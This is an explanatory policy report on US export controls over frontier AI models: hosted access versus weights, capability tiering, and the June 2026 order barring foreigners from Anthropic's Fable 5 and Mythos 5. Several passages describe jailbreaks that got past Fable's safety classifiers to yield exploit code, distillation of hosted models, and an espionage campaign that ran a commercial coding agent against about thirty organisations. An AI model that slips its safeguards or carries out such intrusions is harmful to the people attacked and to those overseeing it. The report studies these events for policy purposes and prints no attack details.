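# Keeping the option to withhold frontier AI models from export

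## How frontier models reach foreign users, and why a government might hold some back

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that ranks among the most capable at a given date. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and help plan a laboratory experiment. A model at the frontier one spring may be ordinary by the next. A few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of these models and sell access to them worldwide.

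A government whose companies build frontier models can let them sell every model abroad, or only older, smaller or more limited ones while the newest stay at home. Until recently this choice was mostly theoretical. Then on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from two models already on sale, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the order lasted 18 days (*America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence*, Chicago Policy Review, 2026).

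### Three ways across a border

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without its developer. A government that may later want a model back therefore has to know where the weights are.

With hosted access, a model stays on the provider's computers. When a user in Osaka types a question into an app, or a company's software sends one automatically, the provider's machines work out the reply and send it back, so only the questions and answers cross the border. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that most of the top American models reach customers only in this form, by paid subscription or through a software connection. The provider can end access at any time, and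 it can also monitor use, remove a tool or substitute a weaker version. Chicago Policy Review compares this with arms exports, noting that a fighter aircraft hardly changes after delivery, whereas the seller of a hosted model can keep changing what the model does and who may use it. A government with legal power over the provider can order any of these steps.

If the provider's computers are abroad, the weights have left the country, and control lasts only as long as the provider alone can access them.

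Some customers want the model's weights. A defence ministry, for example, may refuse to send its documents to a company's machines and insist on running the model on its own. If the developer agrees, it copies the weights to that one customer. The developer can later stop supplying updates and sue for breach of contract, and its government can threaten penalties, but the model keeps running until the customer switches it off. An option to withdraw that depends on the customer's cooperation may be good enough with a close ally, but it is worth very little with a government that has fallen out with Washington.

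The remaining route is publication. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights on the internet, where anyone can download them, adapt them and run them on their own hardware. A government can forbid future releases, but nobody can withdraw a model already published, because existing copies still work even if the developer deletes the original file. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have made publication a large part of their strategy, and Chan also lists American examples, including Google DeepMind's Gemma models and Nvidia's Nemotron.

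Hosted access is thus the only route that leaves full control with the seller's side, but customers can still copy part of a hosted model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A customer can do this by collecting a large number of answers, without access to the weights. Cutting that customer off stops the supply of new answers, but the customer can still train on those already collected.

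### What an export control does

An export control requires a company to get a licence from its government before a particular item goes to a foreigner. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system for commercial goods with military uses. A licence can be required because the item is on a control list, as advanced AI chips are, or because of who will use it or how. A chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is based on the use and the user. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that certain chips are bound for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies from China and some other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The bureau can also impose the requirement by telling an individual company that specified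 items carry an unacceptable risk of ending up in such a data centre.

Export controls fit hosted access poorly because they were developed for things that move. The bureau's earlier guidance was that renting out computing capacity is not an export, since the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that guidance and describes the November rule as a significant exception to it. The exception covers chips, but a hosted model raises much the same question, since its user also receives answers and no software. So although hosted access is technically the easiest route to shut off, the legal power to do so is open to argument.

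A licence requirement applies before an item is exported. The chip rule goes further and can cover chips already installed abroad, whose owners must seek permission if the chips' use changes. But a government can enforce that duty only against owners it can find and compel to comply. A similar duty would be hard to enforce for model weights on a foreign customer's server, and impossible to enforce for weights that have been published.

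### Two views of national advantage

A government's reasons for refusing a sale that would earn its companies money depend on what it thinks a lead in AI is for.

On the adoption-first view, the winner of the AI race is the country whose models the rest of the world builds on. Supporters argue that foreign sales pay for the next generation of models, and that a hospital or tax office that has built its work around one country's systems tends to stay with them and their technical standards. Chicago Policy Review argues that the worldwide spread of American operating systems, smartphones and cloud services let US firms earn abroad, reinvest at home and set defaults that competitors and governments had to accommodate. A May 2024 article in Noema made the related point that nations that spread a technology's benefits best had grown faster over time than those that invented it first. That article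 was about firms, schools and government offices at home, and the adoption-first view extends its argument to customers abroad. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) calls the contest a "diffusion marathon", where diffusion means the spread of a technology into ordinary use.

People who think this way worry about how often Chinese models are downloaded. Chan told the House committee that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In his account, Beijing has largely chosen to pursue adoption rather than race to the frontier, partly because its companies lack the chips and capital to do so.

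The frontier-first view holds that the country with the strongest models wins, regardless of who uses the others. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is critical of this view, describes three ideas behind it that circulated in Washington after the release of ChatGPT: that artificial general intelligence, a machine roughly as able as people across the board, was close; that it would arrive suddenly; and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. The view depends most on the last idea, and the argument for it is that if AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, each advance speeds up the next and the leader's lead grows. On this view, selling access to a frontier model abroad can give away some of that lead. A hosted model that helps a foreign bank clean up its code can also help a foreign intelligence service look for vulnerabilities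 in someone else's, and a competitor can distil any model it can access by training its own model on the outputs.

The two camps disagree mostly about how fast AI will progress, and less about values or China. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman make this explicit in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, also available as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If progress leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and improves itself, even a narrow lead could prove decisive. If progress is "bounded and jagged", with AI that is impressive in mathematics or coding but poor at judgment, and with limits that halt advances for long stretches, then spreading existing AI matters more than reaching the next step first.

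In a fast world, AI advances so quickly that a lead of months brings a large strategic advantage. For example, an American company's model might begin in March to do most of the research on its own successor, and by September that successor might find flaws in other people's software faster than any team can repair them. A country that still had only the March model would then be unable to defend its networks.

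In a slow world AI advances gradually, and advantage comes mainly from wide use, sales and standards. Suppose a hospital chain in Peru is choosing a supplier in this world that same September. The newest model reads scans a little better than the March one and still makes foolish mistakes about which patient is urgent. The chain chooses based on price, the quality of the Spanish and whether the system works with its existing records. Then it trains its staff and keeps the supplier for ten years. A six-month lead at the frontier doesn't affect the choice, but a supplier barred from selling to the chain would lose its business for those ten years.

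The historical case for adoption is weaker than it looks, because operating systems and smartphones spread over years, and their history is a good guide to AI only if everybody also has years to adopt it. The weakness of the frontier-first case is that it depends on a take-off that its supporters expect but have not yet seen. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier companies think superintelligence could come within three to five years if present trends hold. These leaders know the technology better than most people, but they also use that forecast to raise money.

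Sullivan and Feldman treat the ease of copying models as a separate question from the speed of progress. If copying is easy, fast progress may not favor withholding. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* argues that where progress is fast and copying is easy, a lead in computing power is temporary at best, and small states can quickly gain frontier abilities through hosted access and open models. Withholding models would then achieve little.

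The case for withholding a model also depends on what it is used for. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, a great power can restrict access to its AI systems fairly freely if their main value is military. If their value lies in economic growth, a lead is valuable only once the technology has spread through the country's own economy and, ideally, its allies' economies. The case for withholding is therefore strongest when progress is fast, copying is hard and the model is militarily useful, but nobody knows in advance whether all three conditions will hold at once.

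### The American AI Exports Program

American policy currently puts adoption abroad first, at least on paper. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). The order commits the United States to "supporting the global deployment of United States-origin AI technologies" to make other countries less dependent on the technology of America's adversaries. It also created the American AI Exports Program. In November 2026 the government was calling this the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". EXIM, the US export credit bank, attributes the change to another executive order, of 29 September.

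Groups of companies, called consortia, assemble packages that each cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or public administration. American officials present these packages to foreign governments and firms. A buyer with no AI industry of its own can order a full package from one consortium or take only some of the layers. Federal agencies can choose to support the packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. The companies also get help from American diplomats and priority in the queue for export licences.

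Industry groups sent in 78 applications by the 30 June 2026 deadline. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia in mid-November. From 30 November, companies can also apply for support on a single deal without offering all five layers.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the rules for these export packages, and some of them bear directly on withholding. For a model to qualify, Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the entity that holds the rights to it. An open-weight model can qualify on easier terms if a suitable American-owned company deploys and supports it, but never if its developer comes from a "country of concern" such as China. These tests don't consider how capable the model is,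 so a consortium could presumably meet them with last year's model. Each consortium must also explain who will build, own and operate the system, which largely determines whether anyone in America could later switch the model off. The government has promised to promote the packages it selects, but it does not guarantee them an export licence and can still refuse any particular shipment.

Customers may not accept such terms. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios during the June dispute that the sudden removal of the best American models from all foreign use showed that the strategy behind the programme no longer mattered to decision makers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, also quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, thought the removal could turn out to be a one-off, although he expected companies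 to plan for some layer of their package suddenly becoming unavailable. The administration appears to intend to keep both policies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November chip rule, promised both to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology and to keep the sensitive parts of it out of the wrong hands. It is unclear whether a government can sell widely now and still be able to withhold later.

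## Capability tiering: what is held back, from whom and for how long

Capability tiering means giving different foreign customers models of different strength and withholding the strongest from some or all of them. This lets a government's companies sell widely abroad without offering their best models to every customer. For example, a bank in Warsaw and a bank in Chicago could buy from the same American company, but the Chicago bank would get better answers because, as a domestic customer, it has access to a stronger model.

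Country tiering and staged release both resemble capability tiering. Under country tiering, the seller serves some countries and refuses others, but everyone it serves gets the same product. In a staged release, the developer first shows a new model to a few testers or to its own government, then puts the same model on general sale. An American company outside the test group waits as long as a Brazilian one. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme of this kind. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the US government would preview the most capable models before any other "trusted partner". OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 later that month was also a staged release. Testers have a stronger model than everyone else until general sale begins, so a staged release becomes capability tiering if general sale never happens.

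### What a seller can hold back

The simplest option is to hold back the newest generation. Foreign customers buy the previous model and get the current one once Americans move on to the next. If the provider hosts the models, it can impose or lift this restriction account by account. Restricting customers who already use the newer model is just as easy technically but does more damage, because they have to rework whatever they built on it.

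A fixed delay before foreign release is the same restriction with an end date. Customers can plan around it, and officials don't have to decide each time whether a model is old enough to sell. But nobody can know in advance how much a delay will protect. Six months, for example, would hold back very little if AI progress is slow but may cover the whole American lead if it is fast.

Developers also sell models of the same generation in several sizes. The smaller ones are cheaper and faster, and a government could withhold the largest from export. Size is easy to verify but a poor measure of capability, because a new small model may outperform an old large one. A limit based on size therefore goes out of date quickly.

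The provider can also vary the safeguards. Every customer uses the same weights, but for most customers the provider runs a filter that blocks or diverts requests on dangerous subjects, and for a few it switches the filter off. It can change this setting for a single customer in moments, without changing the model. The restriction is only as strong as the filter, though, and people work hard to get past filters. It also works only if the provider hosts the model, since a customer with its own copy of the weights can run them without the filter.

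A provider could also offer the full model without some of its tools. Much of what makes a current model useful, or dangerous, comes from agent features, which let it run programs, search the web and carry out a long task step by step without asking a person. The provider can restore these features at any time, but it will struggle to stop customers from replacing them, because customers can write their own software to pass the model's answers to other programs. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes attackers doing something similar in an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. They built a framework around a commercial coding agent, using largely open-source tools, and had the agent do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations.

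A seller can offer hosted access to a model but withhold the weights. It can lift this restriction at any time but can't reimpose it on a customer that already has a copy.

To hold anything back from particular customers, a seller has to know who its customers are. According to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had no way to verify nationality in real time when the June order arrived, so it switched both models off for everybody. A provider can check a few hundred organisations by hand before granting access, but not a very large number of existing accounts. A tier limited to a short list of approved customers is therefore much easier to enforce than one open to everyone except a long list of banned customers.

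### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first tiered scheme on 13 January 2025, a week before the administration left office. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Federal Register, 2025) is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Its stated reasons were that more capable models could help hostile users develop weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks and run mass surveillance, while trusted users could apply the same models to health care and education. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule first.

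The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, kept almost unrestricted access to American chips and models. About two dozen countries, including China, Russia and Iran, could get almost nothing. Everyone else, including Israel, India, Switzerland and Yemen, fell in between. Harithas (2025) points out in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that Poland and the Baltic states were also in the middle group, despite their strong support for American security policy. He infers that Washington also wanted its partners to have export controls that would stop chips from reaching China. A company's group depended on both where its computers were and where its ultimate parent had its headquarters, so a Chinese firm could not get Japan's level of access by opening an office in Tokyo.

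For models, the rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer has not published its weights) if training it had taken 10^26 or more operations (elementary calculations such as multiplications). Harithas puts GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of 2023 and 2024, at around a tenth of that. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's alert *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), companies from the allied group could mostly receive such weights without a licence if they stored them securely. For companies from anywhere else, the bureau would start from a presumption of refusal.

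An American or allied company could still keep controlled weights in its own data centre in a middle-group country, but only under strict conditions. According to AGORA's online archive copy of the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the weights had to sit on machines that no other organisation used. Any connection fast enough to copy the weights out within six months had to be narrow and specially reviewed to guard against extraction.

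The rule exempted published weights and any closed model no stronger than the best published one. A closed model needed no licence if it was trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model that matched the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks, so each better open release would have raised the threshold. This was sensible, because there is little point in withholding what foreigners can download, but it gave whoever publishes the best open model, possibly a Chinese company, some control over the threshold. The rule was the first American control on model weights. When it came out, no existing model met the threshold, as Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) noted.

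The limits on chips would have had more effect. Each middle-group country could import computing power equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, worth roughly $1.25 billion, or double that after an agreement with Washington. The cap counted processing power, so it would not grow as chips improved. Harithas calculates that it equaled about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. Individual companies that accepted American security requirements could build up to about 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. Gibson Dunn reports that the bureau set these company limits about twelve months, or one generation, behind the computing cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. The rule therefore delayed foreigners in the models they could train themselves.

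The Diffusion Rule was mostly country tiering, applied to chips and to the places where model weights could be stored. It hardly affected which models customers abroad could use. The guidelines for approved data centres did not restrict hosted access, and would have done so only if the United States put equivalent restrictions on computers at home. An insurance company in Jakarta could have used the newest American model on the day it came out, in the same version as an insurer in Ohio.

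### The tiered releases of 2026

Companies built the first working tiers of model strength. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with two levels of safeguard. With Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If a request appears to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, even in the middle of a conversation, and the user sees a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) adds that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

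How much a customer loses depends on its work. Anthropic reported that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, so an accountant or a web designer would rarely have noticed them. But they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to the older model, so a medical laboratory would have used that model for much of its work.

Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards. At launch, only members of Project Glasswing could use it. Glasswing is Anthropic's access programme, run with the US government, for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or provide critical infrastructure. Anthropic planned a similar programme for selected biology researchers, with the biology filter off and the cyber filter on. Fable was on sale "everywhere" at the same price as Mythos. At launch, an organisation could therefore lack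 access to Mythos because of its line of work or because Anthropic had not vetted it, whether it was in the United States or abroad.

Three days later, the Commerce Department made nationality a criterion by barring all foreigners from both models. Within weeks, it again allowed some access based on trust. A second letter, of 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Indian engineer at an approved American power company could then use Mythos 5, even though an Indian power company could not. Fable returned to the public on 1 July, but Mythos went first to approved American institutions. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported that it was still limited to them later that month, while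 Anthropic worked with the government on readmitting Glasswing's foreign members.

The boundary between Fable and Mythos depends on how well the filter works. Before launch, Anthropic offered outsiders a bounty for breaking it, and testers found no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests, in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Amazon researchers then found a narrower jailbreak that got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic added a safeguard against that method but, according to iTnews, told customers that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks was "probably impossible".

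OpenAI also reserved the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers. The public version, which began to reach customers on 3 September 2026, refuses advanced cyber requests. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised wider access and looser cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). This is a staged release unless Google permanently excludes some customers.

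In most of these cases, access depended on whether the customer was trusted, and the customer's line of business mattered mainly because it showed a legitimate need for the dangerous functions. Only the Commerce Department made nationality the formal test. Still, if a company consults one government when drawing up its list of trusted organisations, the list will probably favour organisations from that country. A foreign water company that is left off may never learn whether the reason was its security or its nationality.

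### Weakened encryption and the F-22

The United States has restricted foreigners to a weaker version of a product before. For much of the 1990s, its export rules treated strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, as a weapon. Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web, therefore made one version with 128-bit keys for Americans and an "export-grade" version with 40-bit keys for foreigners. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and 40 bits allow only about a trillion. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in about eight days on spare computers.

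US export rules once tiered encryption by nationality, generally limiting software sent abroad to weak keys. Washington relaxed most of the rules in 2000, after programmers outside the United States wrote their own strong encryption and American companies complained about lost sales. But much software kept the weak mode so that it could still connect to older programs. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone intercepting traffic between a browser and a website tricks them into using export-grade keys that a modern attacker can break. The potential victims included Americans visiting American websites, whose encryption the rules were never intended to weaken.

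The United States refused to export the F-22 stealth fighter but offered allies a substitute. From the late 1990s Congress barred its export, even to Japan, which wanted it. Washington developed the F-35 with allies and sold it to many of them, including Japan. The ban achieved what Congress wanted, because seeing an F-22 fly does not reveal how to build one. It also left the US Air Force as the only customer, and production ended in 2011 after fewer than 200 aircraft.

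Chicago Policy Review's contrast between a delivered aircraft and a hosted model is weaker for the F-35, because its owners rely on American spare parts and software updates. If Washington cut those off, a foreign air force could keep flying its F-35s for a while, but then less and less. A customer of a hosted model similarly depends on the provider, but the provider can end the service in seconds.

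Access to a hosted model is therefore more like an aircraft, but the model's ability is more like a copied program, because customers can copy part of that ability through distillation. The aircraft comparison fails completely once a customer holds the weights, since weights need no spare parts and never wear out.

The encryption case also shows the risk of building two strengths into one product. The 2015 attacks forced strong connections into the weak mode. With Fable and Mythos the risk is the opposite, because both tiers use the same weights and an attacker tries to get unguarded answers from the guarded version. Unlike the browser makers, Anthropic can change a hosted model's safeguards for all customers at once, whereas export-grade encryption survived on computers that nobody had updated.

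### Export-grade intelligence, and models that are already good enough

Chicago Policy Review argued in September 2026 that American policy was heading towards "export-grade intelligence". Washington would encourage sales of everything below the frontier, for the reasons adoption-first supporters give. Each country would get a different version of the frontier systems, with its own delay, monitoring and risk of withdrawal. Access would become a benefit of alliance. Japan, Britain, Australia and a few European states would bargain for better models and firmer guarantees, while other partners would accept tighter monitoring and shorter notice. The labs would remain private businesses, but the government would control who they sold to and what those customers could do, somewhat as it does with arms manufacturers.

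The events of 2026 support only part of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that a provider can run two strengths of one model side by side and move customers between them. But the June order treated Japan no better than Iran, and the companies set their own tiers by vetting individual organisations. To rank allies, Washington would have to combine a list of countries like the one in the Diffusion Rule with a mechanism like Anthropic's for moving customers between models. This is technically possible for hosted models. The essay concedes that the arrangement would last only while the gap in ability was large enough to make American access worth having and allies found the terms tolerable.

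A more basic objection is that the weaker version may already be good enough for the use the government fears. The 2025 espionage campaign did not need a Mythos-class model. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that such campaigns have so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A country that had withheld only its 2026 models would not have prevented them. A government that fears mass phishing or cheap propaganda has even less to gain from withholding the newest model, because those tasks don't require it.

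For harder tasks, the model's generation still matters a great deal. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 on a simulated attack against a company network. In eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on the attack to completing more than half of it. Someone limited to the older models would have posed little danger to that network.

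The paper also reports a July 2026 test by the British and American governments of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws to exploit in the software that runs code inside web browsers. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty of the 41. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest of them finished six or seven times in ten.

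So a weaker model could already break into a poorly defended network occasionally, but it could not do the most difficult exploit work. The comparison also overstates the threat from the closed models, because the testers had switched off their safeguards to measure their full ability. In Anthropic's own tests, which did not include attempts to evade the filter, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks. An attacker who can't get past that filter may get more help from Kimi K3 than from Fable. A government that wants to tier models by strength would therefore have to test each one as foreigners would receive it, on the particular tasks it fears. It can't judge from the release date which models are safe to sell.

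## The order of June 2026 and the power to withhold now

The United States has fully exercised its option to withhold only once, when it barred every foreigner from two Anthropic models for 18 days in June 2026. It had no settled procedure for doing so, and Anthropic could not comply without cutting off Americans too.

### From the letter to the return of Fable 5

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, Lutnick told the company that "until further notice" it needed a licence to export either model to any country or give any foreigner access. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The law firm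 HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that a particular export needs a licence. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to the legal website Just Security. A letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment period that usually precede a general rule. The department can also keep a letter confidential, but Bloomberg published this one on 16 June.

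Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic now needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, move it between foreign countries, transfer it within one, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States. American law treats that last act as an export to the person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but an engineer on a temporary work visa does, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff.

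That evening, Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that both models would go offline for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. Its older models stayed available, so customers everywhere, including Americans, had to use the previous generation for two weeks.

The order followed the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable, and the two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. The former White House AI adviser David Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate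 and that export controls were "a last resort".

Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported tests in which several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of exploit code that Fable had produced. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, also thought the government had overstated the threat and asked it to lift the restrictions.

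Talks began over the weekend and soon took place daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for recipients on an attached list, Annex A, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement for Fable stayed in place. For a few days, selected American institutions had Mythos 5, the stronger version, while the general public, at home and abroad, had neither.

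On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the June controls altogether, and Fable returned the next day. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. By then, Anthropic's added safeguard blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

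The order therefore worked more like a product recall than like the strategic withholding that frontier-first supporters have in mind. Officials wanted a fault fixed, and they lifted the controls once Anthropic had fixed it. Barring foreigners was an odd remedy, because a jailbreak works just as well for criminals in the United States. Officials probably used export law only because it was the fastest power they had.

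### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and one of the regulations made under the Act. The section lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. These controls can take effect before the department has written a general rule. To rely on the section, the department would have to show that Fable and Mythos are technologies of that kind and that Anthropic was exporting them. According to Heal Security, the department had never before used the section against an AI model already on the market.

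Under section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can tell an exporter that specified shipments need a licence if it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, or serve their purposes. The countries include China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give such a finding some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using this provision to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

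A bank in Osaka is not a Chinese intelligence service, though the department could answer that such a service can open an account through a front company in Japan and that Anthropic could not have told the difference. Lutnick did not make that argument in the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The order's worldwide reach presumably depends more on section 4817, which deals with kinds of technology, than on a rule about particular countries.

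Both provisions also require the model to be an item the regulations cover. Mayer Brown believes the order was the first time the department treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a weapon or a machine tool, but Lutnick never identified that item.

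### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, used Fable 5 until the shutdown. Its Canadian staff only sent questions to Anthropic's computers and received answers. If that was an export, something controlled must have gone to Canada. Rozenshtein considers whether it was the weights, the content of the answers or access to the running model.

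The weights are the easiest of these to control, because a copy of them is technology in the ordinary sense. But controlling them would not have affected Legion. It would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, and Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault.

The content of a model's answer might sometimes count as technology. If a model explains how to build a tool for attacking networks, and the regulations already cover such tools, the explanation is arguably information necessary for developing one. The department could then control dangerous answers, but most of Fable's answers are not dangerous. To justify a ban on all use by foreigners, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about that. Harvard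 Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention their answers.

The remaining issue is access, where the government's earlier guidance causes it the most trouble. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security took the view that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The cloud industry has relied on these opinions for years, and they are still on the bureau's website. The bureau also explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

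The government's best reply is that access allows distillation. Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing model access to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, translated from the source code that programmers write and can read. A determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make model access a controlled release.

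The comparison is useful but limited. It supports the case of a French engineer working in Chicago more than that of Legion's staff in Canada, since sending object code abroad is still an export. Distillation may also be a more practical way to copy a model than reverse engineering is to copy a large program. These points might give Congress good reason to control access, but they do not show that it has already done so.

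Congress seems to have thought that existing export controls did not cover remote use of controlled American technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to such use. The bureau had argued for the bill, as WilmerHale notes, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The bill had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass it. Even if it passed, the department would have to show that an AI model is an item covered by the regulations. The bill also might not support a ban on customers in Canada or Japan, since Congress has described it as a measure against "foreign adversaries".

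The government could have tried sanctions law instead. The Treasury already bars Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so it has experience of controlling a service that involves no shipment. But the statute behind most sanctions forbids controls on "informational materials", which include books and films and might also include a model's answers. The Harvard Law Review considers sanctions law an even weaker legal basis than export law.

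No court settled these questions in Legion's case. The company sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The order was lifted a week later, and Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims. The government is therefore free to make the same argument again. Under the published guidance, though, it would probably struggle to defend a ban on ordinary hosted use and find a control on weights easier to defend.

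### Withholding by request

Executive Order 14409 set up the voluntary preview scheme ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The scheme is meant to let the government and "trusted partners" find and repair weaknesses in important software before a model's general release. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Sen, 2026) describes the procedure. National security agencies build a classified test of how well a model can attack computer networks. A developer may then ask whether its unreleased model is strong enough to qualify, give the government up to 30 days of early access, and help choose the partners. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any intention to create a mandatory licence.

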